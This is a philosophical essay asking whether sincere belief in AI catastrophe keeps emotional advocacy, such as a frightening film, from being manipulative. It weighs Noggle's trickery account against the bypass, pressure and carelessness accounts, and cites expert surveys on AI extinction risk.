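# Whether sincere belief in AI catastrophe makes emotional advocacy non-manipulative

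## The charge of manipulation and the reply that the advocate believes it

Emotional advocacy is public persuasion that works partly through fear, guilt, anger, vivid images or stories. People who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe often use it, and critics accuse them of manipulating the public. A common reply is that the advocates believe what they say. Whether the reply works depends on what an advocate has to believe and on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute.

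Suppose an advocate shows a short film at a public meeting and then asks the audience to write to their representatives. The film follows one family through the week in which an AI system that runs a company's laboratories releases an engineered virus, and it ends with the family's house silent. A critic calls the film manipulation because it frightened the audience without giving them any reason to think that any of this will happen. The advocate replies that she believes every word of it.

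She answered his complaint about the film by talking about herself. He has not accused her of lying, and his complaint does not depend on it. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 US presidential race between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. In the advertisement, a small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb explodes, and a voiceover insinuates that Goldwater is likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a standard example of political manipulation, yet Noggle points out that it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear.

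Manipulation here means influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually find objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with ten tactics that one person might try on another when reasons have failed. One is to draw the other person's attention to something she fears and heighten the fear. Another is to put her in an emotional state that makes an option seem more appropriate than it really is. Only the second tactic involves an error by definition, since a heightened fear might be exactly as strong as the danger warrants. The advocate thinks the fear her film produces is proportionate in this way.

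### The sincerity defence and the accounts that reject it

Four accounts of manipulation bear on her answer.

On the trickery account, manipulating someone means trying to give them a faulty belief, desire, emotion or reason. Deception is one form of manipulation, and so is a guilt trip that leaves a person feeling guiltier than she should.

On the bypass account, manipulation is influence that avoids or undermines a person's reasoning. Its defenders judge the method of influence (some ask whether it is covert), not whether the persuader believes the message.

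On the pressure account, non-coercive pressure such as guilt or nagging is enough for manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early example of a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he refuses, though nobody has convinced him that he needs it.

On the carelessness account, which Michael Klenk proposed in 2022, a persuader manipulates someone if she influences him without caring whether her method shows him good reasons. A persuader who chooses a method only because it works is therefore manipulating.

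The advocate's answer makes sense as an argument from the trickery account. Written out, the sincerity defence has four premises.

1. An influence is manipulative only if it is an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, desire, emotion or reason. *(Defenders of the bypass, pressure and carelessness accounts deny this.)*
2. A belief, desire, emotion or reason is faulty only if the persuader thinks it faulty. *(Trickery theorists who prefer an objective standard deny this.)*
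3. The advocate believes her warning. *(No account denies this; it is a fact about her, or it is not.)*
4. An advocate who believes her warning does not think that anything she is trying to give her audience is faulty. *(No account needs to deny this either, but it is often false.)*

Therefore, the advocate is not manipulating her audience.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. Those who reject premise 1 do so for different reasons. A bypass theorist can grant that the film's message is true and still object that viewers accepted it without using their own judgement. A pressure theorist would ask whether the audience signed because refusing had become uncomfortable. Klenk would ask whether the advocate, despite her conviction, ever considered if a silent house is evidence of anything.

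Trickery theorists disagree about premise 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Claudia Mills and the early Noggle count a state of mind as faulty if the persuader thinks it is (a persuader-relative standard), while Jason Hanna counts it as faulty if it actually is (an objective standard). Anne Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. Under the objective standard, a sincere advocate who is wrong about AI manipulates everyone she persuades, so nobody can say whether she is a manipulator without first settling how dangerous AI is. That makes the charge nearly useless between people who disagree about the danger, since each side will conclude that only the other is manipulating people.

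### Whether it is manipulation and whether it is wrong

Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that the advocate is not manipulating anyone, not that she was right to show the film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). Ordinary speech often doesn't separate them, because calling something manipulation usually means condemning it. Allen Wood has argued against making condemnation part of the definition. He thinks it is better to use the word for some objective fact about a situation and then argue about whether that fact is a reason for blame. Most philosophers agree, though some, including Marcia Baron, still expect a good definition to explain why people disapprove of manipulation.

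Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong on balance. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A milder view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed. Another is that it is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it, which lapses altogether in some situations. If the interrogator could get the location just as easily by honest means, the *pro tanto* view implies that he ought to prefer them, while the *prima facie* view gives him no moral reason to once the presumption has lapsed. Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption lapses in some settings and that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong in the rest. The presumption plausibly lapses for drama, and the advocate's film would draw no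 complaint in a cinema. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since Cohen defines it broadly enough to include much of the tact that social life depends on.

An advocate who expects extinction could use the bomb argument and admit that the film is manipulative, but plead that everyone's life is at stake. People on both sides confuse this defence with the defence from sincerity. The plea from the stakes concedes the charge of manipulation and is only as good as her grounds for thinking the danger real, whereas the sincerity defence denies the charge and requires only that she holds the belief, on good grounds or bad. Saying that the film is for the audience's own good would not settle much either, because hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person manipulated. An influence can also be wrong without being manipulative,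 as when someone honestly but negligently raises a false alarm in a crowded building.

### How common the belief is

Premise 3 would be hard to believe if nobody who knew the subject thought AI was dangerous. The advocate uses "AI catastrophe" to mean human extinction or a comparably large disaster caused by advanced AI. Other writers include much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. But in that study an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, which is terrible but far less severe than extinction.

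The standard figures for extinction itself are three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it included four such questions and that the median was about 5% on three and 10% on the fourth. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses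 the 2023 answers as its benchmark for what researchers think.

There are reasons to discount these numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey's framing inflates the danger. A University College London team got a different picture by asking more than 4,000 researchers different questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) suggest that a few powerful voices push public debate towards extreme promises and threats. In their survey, conducted in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025), 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as much of each, and only 9% saw more risks. The team also asked an open question about what worried researchers most. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the survey suggests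 they are not.

The two surveys conflict less than the headlines suggest. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, expect AI to do more good than harm, and name a more immediate problem when asked what worries her. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Both surveys predate much of the recent progress in AI, and opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. People can hold that view about policy without expecting extinction. Some researchers publicly give their own estimates of the chance of extinction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more in September 2026, in The Jerusalem Post's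 *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and called that "ridiculously high".

So premise 3 can certainly be true of well-informed people. But the belief common among survey respondents is that there is a serious chance of catastrophe, while the film shows a catastrophe happening without giving a probability.

### Five things to be sincere about

An advocate who says "I believe every word of it" could mean at least five things, and can be sincere about some of them and insincere about others.

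The most obvious belief at issue is the conclusion that AI threatens a catastrophe. An advocate who privately thought this was nonsense and showed the film to raise money could not use the sincerity defence.

The advocate may also overstate her confidence. If she would tell friends the chance is 5% but tells the meeting that AI *will* kill their children, she believes in the danger but misreports how firmly she believes in it, and the encyclopedia lists this sort of exaggeration among its tactics. An observer can't detect it from the film, because sincere people differ so much in how likely they think catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar extinction question was between 40% and 60%. The comparison with researchers is rough, because the audience had chosen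 to come and the question differed slightly from the one researchers answered. Still, a sentence that would be candid from someone in that audience could be a gross overstatement from the median researcher.

She also offers reasons, if only by implication, and they may not be the ones that persuaded her. Perhaps a technical argument about how AI systems acquire goals convinced her, and she chose the virus because it gets an audience's attention. Mills describes the manipulator as someone who uses reasons as tools, so that "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept.

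Dowding's conditions also rule out appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share, which seems slightly wrong. A campaigner who has given the same talk two hundred times may no longer feel anything, but that does not make her a fraud. The relevant standard is how strong an emotion she thinks is appropriate. If she thinks that a 5% risk calls for steady concern but edits a film to produce terror, she is trying to make people feel an emotion that she herself considers excessive.

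Finally, the audience may be wrong about whom the advocate speaks for. Suppose it takes her for a worried citizen, but a company that stands to gain from new regulation wrote her script and paid for the hall. She may sincerely believe everything she says about AI, but the audience is still mistaken about why it is hearing it. Some philosophers consider this kind of mistake central to manipulation. Radim Belohrad, for example, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones.

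Premise 4 is true only of an advocate who is sincere about all five. So a critic can accept the trickery account, including its persuader-relative standard, and grant that the advocate really fears a catastrophe, but still press the charge of manipulation by asking what odds she gives in private or who paid for the film.

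## The famine appeal and the sincere racist: manipulation as trickery

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle developed the version of the trickery account that the sincerity defence needs. He had noticed that people who would never assault or rob anyone often manipulate their friends and families, and that philosophers had written little about it. He thought they might have overlooked manipulation that deceives nobody, and so assumed that an explanation of why deception is wrong would cover all manipulation. For example, an adult sulks until his friend, who already knew he was upset, gives in. Satan truthfully reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. According to a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.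 Noggle wanted a definition that would cover both these cases and ordinary swindles, and show what is wrong with all of them.

### Three levers and their ideal settings

Noggle describes a manipulator as operating another person like a machine, by adjusting the three psychological levers of belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings, which people try to reach in their own thinking, and a person acts manipulatively by trying to move someone else's levers away from those settings. Since few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with, Noggle adds in a note that he strictly means moving the levers further from the ideal than they already are.

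Beliefs should be true, and a person making a decision should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to what she is deciding. A liar tries to make someone believe what is false. Subtler methods keep someone from attending to what is relevant, by pointing to red herrings, burying important facts under unimportant ones, or leaving something out, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go on overheads, including large salaries. Shakespeare's Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful largely by insinuation. Once Othello is suspicious, he treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence, though he would normally have thought nothing of it.

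A person's desires should match her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Temptation disrupts this match by making her most want something she thinks is only second best. Conditioning can disrupt it too, since Skinner came to want to be near the door without believing he had any reason to go there. The advocate's film about the family and the virus hardly acts on viewers' desires.

The famine appeal works mainly on emotion, and Noggle's ideals for emotion are more complicated. An emotion should rest on true beliefs. Othello's jealousy is inappropriate because Desdemona is faithful. An emotion should also fit the situation. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Only some sadness is appropriate, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry about it. Paul is manipulating Peter even if everything he says about the picnic is true.

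Noggle takes a further ideal from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions direct attention. Fear, for instance, makes people notice an approaching tornado. An emotion that works properly makes a fact stand out only as much as it matters to the decision at hand. For example, Jack and Jill might be arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack knows that Jill is easier to bully when she is anxious, so he reminds her that her employer may soon lay people off. The danger to her job may be real and her anxiety reasonable, but neither has anything to do with which family they should visit.

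A film about AI could go wrong in all of these ways, by frightening people about something that is not going to happen, making them furious with a company's engineers when worry would be more appropriate, or making one kind of disaster so vivid that they overlook a likelier one. But the advocate and her critic will disagree about whether any of this has happened, so a definition of manipulation must specify whose view of the ideal settings counts.

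### Why the persuader's view counts

Noggle considered three answers, the first being that the ideals might be objective, so that an advocate manipulates people if she tries to make them more afraid than the danger really calls for. He did not think this promising, because nobody has a procedure for working out which information is relevant to which situation, and reasonable people disagree about whether something calls for anger or annoyance, hope or worry. There may not even be an objective standard for emotions.

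Noggle preferred to use the settings that the persuader thinks ideal for the target. These may differ from the ones she thinks ideal for herself, since what someone ought to feel or attend to depends on his situation. If the ideals were instead whatever the target thinks they are, and he considered all fear of AI silly, then anyone who tried to frighten him would be manipulating him, however accurate the warning.

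Noggle gave two reasons for this choice. The first is a parallel with lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what she says, not on whether it is true. If manipulation by deception worked differently, someone could manipulate people by telling them what she took to be true and relevant, or could tell a sneaky lie without manipulating anyone, and both results seem wrong. The second is that if the persuader's view counts for belief, symmetry suggests that it should count for desire and emotion too.

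His other reason is that a person ought to be able to tell whether she is manipulating someone. She may not know what is objectively appropriate or what her target considers ideal, but she knows what she herself considers ideal for him. If we want people to obey a rule against manipulation, we should define manipulation so that they can tell when they are breaking the rule.

The parallel with lying is convincing for claims of fact but weaker for emotion. Noggle himself says later in the paper that the practice of making assertions has a built-in expectation of truthfulness, whereas social life generally has no such expectation about manipulation. The other reason assumes that people know their own motives, which Marcia Baron and Kate Manne doubt. That reason is also a better argument about blame than about definition, because one could agree that it is unfair to blame a person for manipulation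 she couldn't have recognised and still say that she manipulated someone.

Still, the sincerity defence needs a persuader-relative standard for its second premise, and the critic has to consider what the advocate thinks as well as what her film does.

### Three acquittals

Noggle tests his account on an appeal about a famine. Someone reminds him of starving children in Rwanda and describes their suffering vividly, to make him sad enough to give it the weight she thinks it morally deserves. Noggle thinks this is obviously not manipulation, because she is trying to move his emotions towards what she considers appropriate. He calls such influence "non-rational counselling". It isn't rational argument, since the details may add nothing to what he already knew. The same method would be manipulative if she thought he was already sad enough and wanted to make him sadder, perhaps to get a larger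 donation.

So for Noggle no list of manipulative techniques can be right. Skinner's students used conditioning to manipulate him, but a psychologist may use it as therapy, to give a patient desires that fit her own beliefs about what she has reason to do. In his 2021 survey, Noggle adds the example of Churchill's wartime speeches. Churchill designed many of them to stir the emotions, but it seems implausible to call them manipulative for that reason.

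The advocate will say that her film is like the famine appeal. It has the same form, but it has to change people's beliefs as well as their feelings. The man who hears about the famine already believes that the children are starving, and the speaker only wants him to feel it. Many people at the public meeting do not yet believe that AI will kill anybody, and a story about an invented family is not much evidence that it will. On Noggle's account, this counts against the advocate only if she also thinks the story is poor evidence. If she considers the film a fair picture of what is coming, she is trying to give her audience the right beliefs and feelings, and Noggle would not call her manipulative.

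The next case is harder to accept as non-manipulative. A racist tries to make other people afraid of a racial group, and he sincerely believes the fear is appropriate. Noggle says we cannot accuse him of acting manipulatively, because he is not trying to move anyone away from what he takes to be the ideal. His view of the ideal is false, and he is to blame for holding it, but he is not manipulating people, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. Noggle thinks some beliefs are so pernicious that merely having them can be highly immoral, so a sincere racist might be worse than someone who pretends to be racist for gain, even though only the pretender manipulates anyone.

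Gillian Brock put a similar case to Noggle as a counterexample, in which an advertiser uses the usual non-rational methods of the trade but sincerely believes in the product. Some people find it counterintuitive to call this advertiser non-manipulative. Noggle replies that the sincerity is what makes the influence non-manipulative, although he doubts there are many such advertisers. The advertising might still be immoral for other reasons.

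He treats much sulking the same way. A child who sulks may really believe that his troubles matter more than other people's. If so, he is selfish and mistaken, but he is not manipulating his parents.

These verdicts are consistent, but an advocate cleared of manipulation on these terms has established only that she means well by her own standards, which is equally true of the racist. Noggle mentions that we can still criticise a counsellor for being pushy, or for failing to respect someone's right to reject her advice.

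### How much fear the advocate intends

Whether an emotional appeal passes Noggle's test depends partly on the amount of emotion involved. In his example, Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks it is rational for Jones to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have on Jones's anger.

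The same questions apply to the advocate. Suppose we rate fear from 0 (complete calm) to 10 (terror). Given how likely she believes catastrophe is, she thinks the people at her meeting ought to be at 6. She has two cuts of the film, the original, which ends with the silent house, and a harsher one that shows the family dying. She expects the harsher cut to leave people terrified.

| Film and audience | Fear she thinks apt | Fear she thinks they have | Fear she expects to cause | Distance from apt, before and after |
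|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3, then 0 |
| Harsher cut | 6 | 3 | 10 | 3, then 4 |
| Harsher cut, calmer audience | 6 | 1 | 10 | 5, then 4 |

If she shows the original cut, she is not acting manipulatively, because she thinks her audience is too calm and is trying to correct this. If she shows the harsher cut to the same people, she is acting manipulatively. She believes in the catastrophe just as much, but she expects this cut to leave them further from the right amount of fear than they were before.

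The calmer audience is a problem for Noggle's note about people who already fall short of the ideal. Their fear starts at 1 and ends at 10, so by the advocate's own standard the harsher cut brings them slightly closer to the ideal of 6. It would be odd if she could avoid manipulating viewers just by choosing ones who were calm enough to start with. The natural fix is to treat too little fear and too much fear as separate faults. She is then trying to replace one fault with another, and trying to give someone a fault is manipulative on the trickery account.

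She might say that fear fades, and that she wants it at 10 during the meeting so that it will still be at 6 when people write to their representatives a month later. In another note, Noggle discusses a similar case, in which a person manipulates someone into a state that is not ideal as a step towards one that is. He still calls this manipulation, but thinks it may sometimes be permissible, depending on how much the final state matters, how bad the intermediate state is and whether there was any other way.

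All the numbers in the table are the advocate's own estimates. If she misjudges her audience, and they were already at 6 before the original cut pushed them to 9, she has frightened them too much but has not acted manipulatively. If she shows the harsher cut and they laugh at it, she has still acted manipulatively, even though the attempt failed.

This makes the charge very difficult to prove. Noggle accepts that, and concludes that we should teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation and be slow to punish other people's. A person's friends are best placed to know her intentions, and they usually have better ways of dealing with her than blame.

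Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, is less pessimistic, because we judge other people's intentions from their conduct all the time. He imagines a television preacher who has been announcing the end of the world for ten years, advertises survival supplies on the same programme, and has become quite wealthy. Dunstan does not think we can be certain she is insincere, but he thinks her financial stake supports a presumption that she is manipulating her followers. It is only a presumption, since a sincere preacher might sell the same supplies. Evidence that she kept none at home would be much stronger. Likewise, an advocate's fundraising is weaker evidence about her sincerity than a private message in which she calls her own film hysterical.

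There may also be no single advocate whose intentions determine whether an appeal is manipulative. Noggle points out that dozens of people can work on a campaign advertisement, and they may think differently about it. Suppose that a film's director considers 6 the right amount of fear, its editor wants terror, and the woman who presents it at the meeting has never thought about the question. Whether the film is manipulative might depend on whether everyone who made it thought the fear excessive, whether most of them did, or whether the person with the final say did. Noggle raises these possibilities without choosing among them. A campaign group that defends its appeal as sincere should therefore explain whose sincerity it means.

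### Believing the conclusion but not the argument

An advocate who is certain of the catastrophe may still mislead her audience when arguing for it. The plainest example is the noble lie, a falsehood told for the listener's own good or for everybody's. Suppose the advocate tells the meeting that a government laboratory has already lost control of an AI system and covered it up. She knows this is false, but she says it because she believes that the real danger is just as serious and that people will not act unless they think it has begun. She is sincere about the catastrophe, yet she is trying to give her audience a belief that she thinks is false, which on Noggle's definition is direct deception and therefore manipulation. The sincerity defence therefore fails at premise 4, even though premise 3 is true, and she can rely only on the plea from the stakes.

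Emphasis can also manipulate people without any false statement. In an example Noggle adapted from a referee's suggestion, two people at a dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One mentions a new chemistry finding to the other, a chemist, knowing that he will ruminate on it at length and annoy the person they both want to impress. Her remark is manipulative, even though the finding is real and he may be grateful to hear about it, because she made it to distract him from what she thinks matters at that moment. An advocate does something similar if she thinks an engineered virus is one of the least likely ways for AI to kill people but builds her film around it because viruses frighten them, hoping they will take it for the main danger. On this account, there is nothing wrong with her choice if she thinks the virus fairly illustrates a wider threat.

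Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case that tests how far this reasoning should go. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Biden, and the case supposes that there is good evidence in Biden's favour. Bart's other commitments, such as his views about whom to trust, prevent him from taking in any of it. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys and his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys should hold office. Bart reaches a conclusion that is reasonable on the evidence, but the evidence is not why he reaches it. Kelly thinks that a belief needs support from reasons the believer can appreciate, so by his own standards he has given Bart a faulty belief. The trickery account therefore implies that Kelly has manipulated Bart, though Klenk is not sure that he has.

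The trickery account seems more natural here. Kelly knows that donkeys are no reason to vote for anyone, and he uses them because they will work on Bart. The case looks innocent because it ends well, but a noble lie may also end well.

### The sincere cult leader

Jason Hanna objects to persuader-relative standards with the example of a cult leader who recruits followers by the usual apparently manipulative tactics, short of coercion. The leader sincerely believes that these tactics help recruits see the truth and decide prudently whether to join. Noggle's account seems to imply that the leader is not manipulating anyone. Hanna thinks such good intentions are not enough to make the leader's conduct non-manipulative.

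Dunstan defends the trickery account by looking at the tactics one at a time. In "love bombing", for example, members of a cult shower a newcomer with attention and affection to win his trust quickly. The affection is by definition exaggerated. The leader may believe every word of the doctrine, but he knows that the members do not love someone they have just met, and he directs them to make the newcomer think they do. One intended fault is enough for manipulation, even if the leader believes that the recruit will be better off on the whole. Dunstan would not call a man a manipulator if he believed he was the messiah and gained followers by telling people so in ordinary conversation.

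This is a good reply, and it works against emotional advocacy too. But it succeeds because insincerity is part of what "love bombing" means. Dunstan is less convincing when he treats conditioning as manipulative whatever the persuader thinks, because Noggle's psychologist conditions her patient without manipulating her. He reaches his conclusion by defining conditioning as producing a desire without any corresponding belief, which the psychologist does not do. A frightening film is closer to conditioning than to love bombing, since someone can make and show one without pretending anything. If a cult leader or an advocate is sincere about every step, then on a persuader-relative account they are not manipulating anyone.

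Hanna prefers an objective standard. For him manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse, whether or not the persuader thinks it is worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has also taken an objective view. By Hanna's standard the cult leader manipulates, and presumably so does the sincere racist, because his listeners reason worse once he has frightened them. Observers can also reach a verdict without knowing what the persuader believes. Being right about AI would not be enough to clear an advocate of manipulation, because a film can make people reason badly about a real danger.

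An objective standard has a drawback that Noggle foresaw. Under it, a person who carefully tells others what she takes to be true and relevant, in a tone she thinks suits it, may have manipulated them because she was wrong about which tone was suitable. Most people would call that a mistake. "Manipulation" normally implies something sly, and an objective standard drops that implication.

Anne Barnhill, who thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point, defines manipulation without mentioning an attempt. She writes that it is directly influencing someone so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are likely not to be in the present context. Excessive fear plausibly fits this definition even when the danger is real, because it is typically against a person's interest. An advocate could therefore be manipulating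 people even if being a little too frightened would be in their interest in this case.

If Barnhill is right about usage, neither the advocate nor her critic is misusing the word "manipulative". He may mean that the film left people with a distorted picture, while she means that she never intended to distort anything. They could both be correct, and they would do better to argue about whether the picture is distorted.

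### Bad reasons, missing reasons and carelessness

Claudia Mills had proposed something close to Noggle's view a year earlier, in 1995. In her account, a manipulator tries to change people's beliefs and desires by giving them reasons or arguments that the manipulator knows are bad, disguised as good ones. Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion follow the same idea.

Mills and Noggle agree that the persuader's own opinion is what counts, and where beliefs are concerned their accounts are nearly parallel. They come apart when nobody is offering any reasons. Skinner's students did not give him a bad argument for standing in the hallway, because they gave him no argument at all. Noggle thinks that part of what is frustrating about such manipulation is that the manipulator has stopped dealing in reasons altogether. (Mills later widened her view to match his, according to Klenk.)

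The two accounts can judge the film differently. If the advocate hopes viewers will take the family's story as evidence, and knows that an invented story is not evidence, she manipulates them on either account. If she only wants to terrify them, and does not care whether they think they have learned anything, Mills's original definition does not easily cover her, but Noggle can still object to the excessive fear.

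Klenk thinks trickery accounts are all wrong about where manipulation lies. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. This is clearly manipulative, yet Mark is not obviously trying to give Carola a false belief or an inappropriate feeling. Noggle explained sulking as an attempt to make one person's preferences seem more important than they are. That explanation fits Mark less well, because a husband's threat to injure himself really is an important consideration.

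Another of Klenk's examples is a politician who wins an election by giving voters good arguments for protecting the environment, though she does not care about the environment. The voters have accepted good arguments for a true conclusion, so it is hard to see which ideal she made them fall short of. Klenk considers the reply that voters ought not to act on disingenuous influence, but rejects it as nearly circular, since it comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a rule against being manipulated. A trickery theorist can answer more simply that if the politician led voters to believe she cared about the environment, she intentionally gave them a false belief about herself. This answer fails if she never gave that impression, but then it is less clear that she manipulated anyone.

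Klenk's example of a school cafeteria is harder to answer. The manager puts healthy food where children are most likely to take it, which Klenk assumes is manipulation. The manager wants the children to eat salad and has no wish to damage their reasoning; if they choose it for poor reasons, that is a side effect. An advocate may be in the same position. She wants people to write to their representatives and does not care whether they are suitably concerned or terrified. She is not trying to make anyone's fear excessive, so a definition that depends on her aims does not cover her. To include such cases, Dunstan extends the trickery account to people who influence others without trying to avoid leading them astray. Klenk would replace the account with one based entirely on carelessness.

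Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, finds an ambiguity in the persuader-relative standard. Noggle's persuader has a view about which beliefs and feelings would be ideal for her target, but it is unclear whether she must have tried to see things from the target's position or whether any view will do. Werner argues that an account centred on the persuader must take into account whether her view is valid, and he proposes also requiring that she identify with the person she is influencing.

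Under such a requirement, the sincere racist might no longer be cleared of manipulation, since he has probably never tried to see the situation as his listeners would, let alone as the people he wants them to fear would. The advocate would have to make that effort to be cleared. She has lived with the idea of extinction for years, and may think that everyone ought to feel as she does. A father of three who is hearing about it for the first time, and can do little except write a letter, might reasonably need something different. She could sincerely believe that 6 is the right level of fear for him without ever having asked what feeling it would be like for him. Whether a poorly grounded belief about AI should also weaken the defence is a further question.

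### Manipulation as causing mistakes

Noggle has since revised his account to deal with pressure. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he conceded that trickery accounts and pressure accounts each explain only some of the clear cases, and proposed that the cases are united by the attempt to get someone to make a mistake. *Manipulation* (2025) develops this into what he calls the Mistake Account. Adopting a false belief or an exaggerated fear is one sort of mistake. Another is acting akratically, or against one's own better judgement, and Noggle thinks manipulative pressure works by producing this sort. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging, while believing the purchase is a bad idea, has made a mistake without being tricked.

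The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this claim about pressure may not convince everyone. Carola is a difficult case for it. If she eats the lunch because she sensibly judges a bad meal better than an injured husband, she has not acted against her better judgement.

Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt in 1996 and again in 2020, but the short definition in his 2025 book describes how an influence operates, by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. This change matters for a sincere persuader because, taken literally, the new definition could cover a sincere advocate whose film gives people an exaggerated fear, whatever she intended. But the definition does not specify who decides what counts as a mistake. If the persuader decides, she is no more a manipulator than she was under the 1996 definition. Noggle devotes a separate chapter to perspective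 and intent, so the short definition alone does not prove that he has changed his mind about the sincere racist.

Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is bad has also changed, and this may matter more to the advocate. In 1996 he held that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator intends to lead someone astray, and so fails to respect that person as a rational and moral agent. A sincere advocate has no such intention. In 2025 he holds that manipulation is bad because making a mistake is bad, although it can be justified in extreme situations. Shlomo Cohen doubts that mistakes are bad in a way that explains why manipulation is bad, and the two philosophers are continuing a debate that De Marco and Davies introduced in 2026 in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. If Noggle's 2025 view is right, an advocate who sincerely gives her audience a false belief has done much of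 what makes manipulation bad, even if "manipulation" is the wrong word for it.

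## The subliminal advertisement and the graphic warning: manipulation as bypassing reason

Subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker than its reputation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If it worked the way people commonly suppose, a cinema could flash the words "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and people would go out and buy Coke without having thought about it. Most people would call this manipulation, and the bypass account explains why: the words would influence people without engaging their reasoning.

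Suppose the advertiser sincerely believes that Coke is good for people. His advertisement still seems manipulative. Perhaps the profit motive is affecting our judgement, so suppose instead that a city's health department flashes "Drink water" during a heatwave, because its doctors believe, correctly, that people are drinking too little. The doctors mean well and have nothing to gain, but it would still be natural to say they are manipulating the audience.

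Noggle's 1996 account has difficulty explaining why the doctors' message would be manipulative. They are trying to give people a desire that fits what those people already believe they have reason to do. The psychologist does the same when she conditions her patient, and Noggle held that she was not manipulating the patient. A bypass theorist concludes that Noggle used the wrong test, because whether a message is manipulative depends on how it works, and this one works the same way whatever the doctors believe.

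The cinema example proves a little less than that. A smoker who buys a recording of subliminal messages to help her quit is influenced in the same way, with just as little reasoning, but nobody would accuse the manufacturer of manipulating her, because she knows about the messages and chose to hear them. So people may object to the cinema's secrecy, or to the lack of consent, more than to the absence of reasoning. Bypass theorists disagree about which of these features makes an influence manipulative, and the answer affects whether the advocate's film counts as manipulation.

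### No deliberation at all

On the strictest version of the account, an influence is manipulative if it produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. Hypnosis and conditioning would qualify if they were as powerful as people imagine. Eric Cave also counts appeals to unconscious motives as manipulative, though he does not claim that all manipulation takes this form. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) takes his examples from the philosophy of free will. In one, a dean who wants an academic named Beth to work harder hires psychologists who brainwash her into it.

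Viewers of the film, by contrast, are deliberating, however frightened they are. When the camera stops on the silent house, they understand what has happened to the family, connect it with the AI system in the laboratory, and then decide whether to write to their representatives. Some will decide not to.

Unfortunately, almost no one else counts as manipulative by this standard either. None of the ten tactics in the encyclopedia's opening list would be manipulation, because a person who gives in to a guilt trip or to nagging has still thought about what to do. Gorin makes the same point with a politician, Jones, who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to win religious voters. Jones plausibly manipulates these voters, even though his plan works only if they reason. They have to notice the quotations, infer that he is like them, and treat this as grounds for voting for him.

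### Influence that people do not notice

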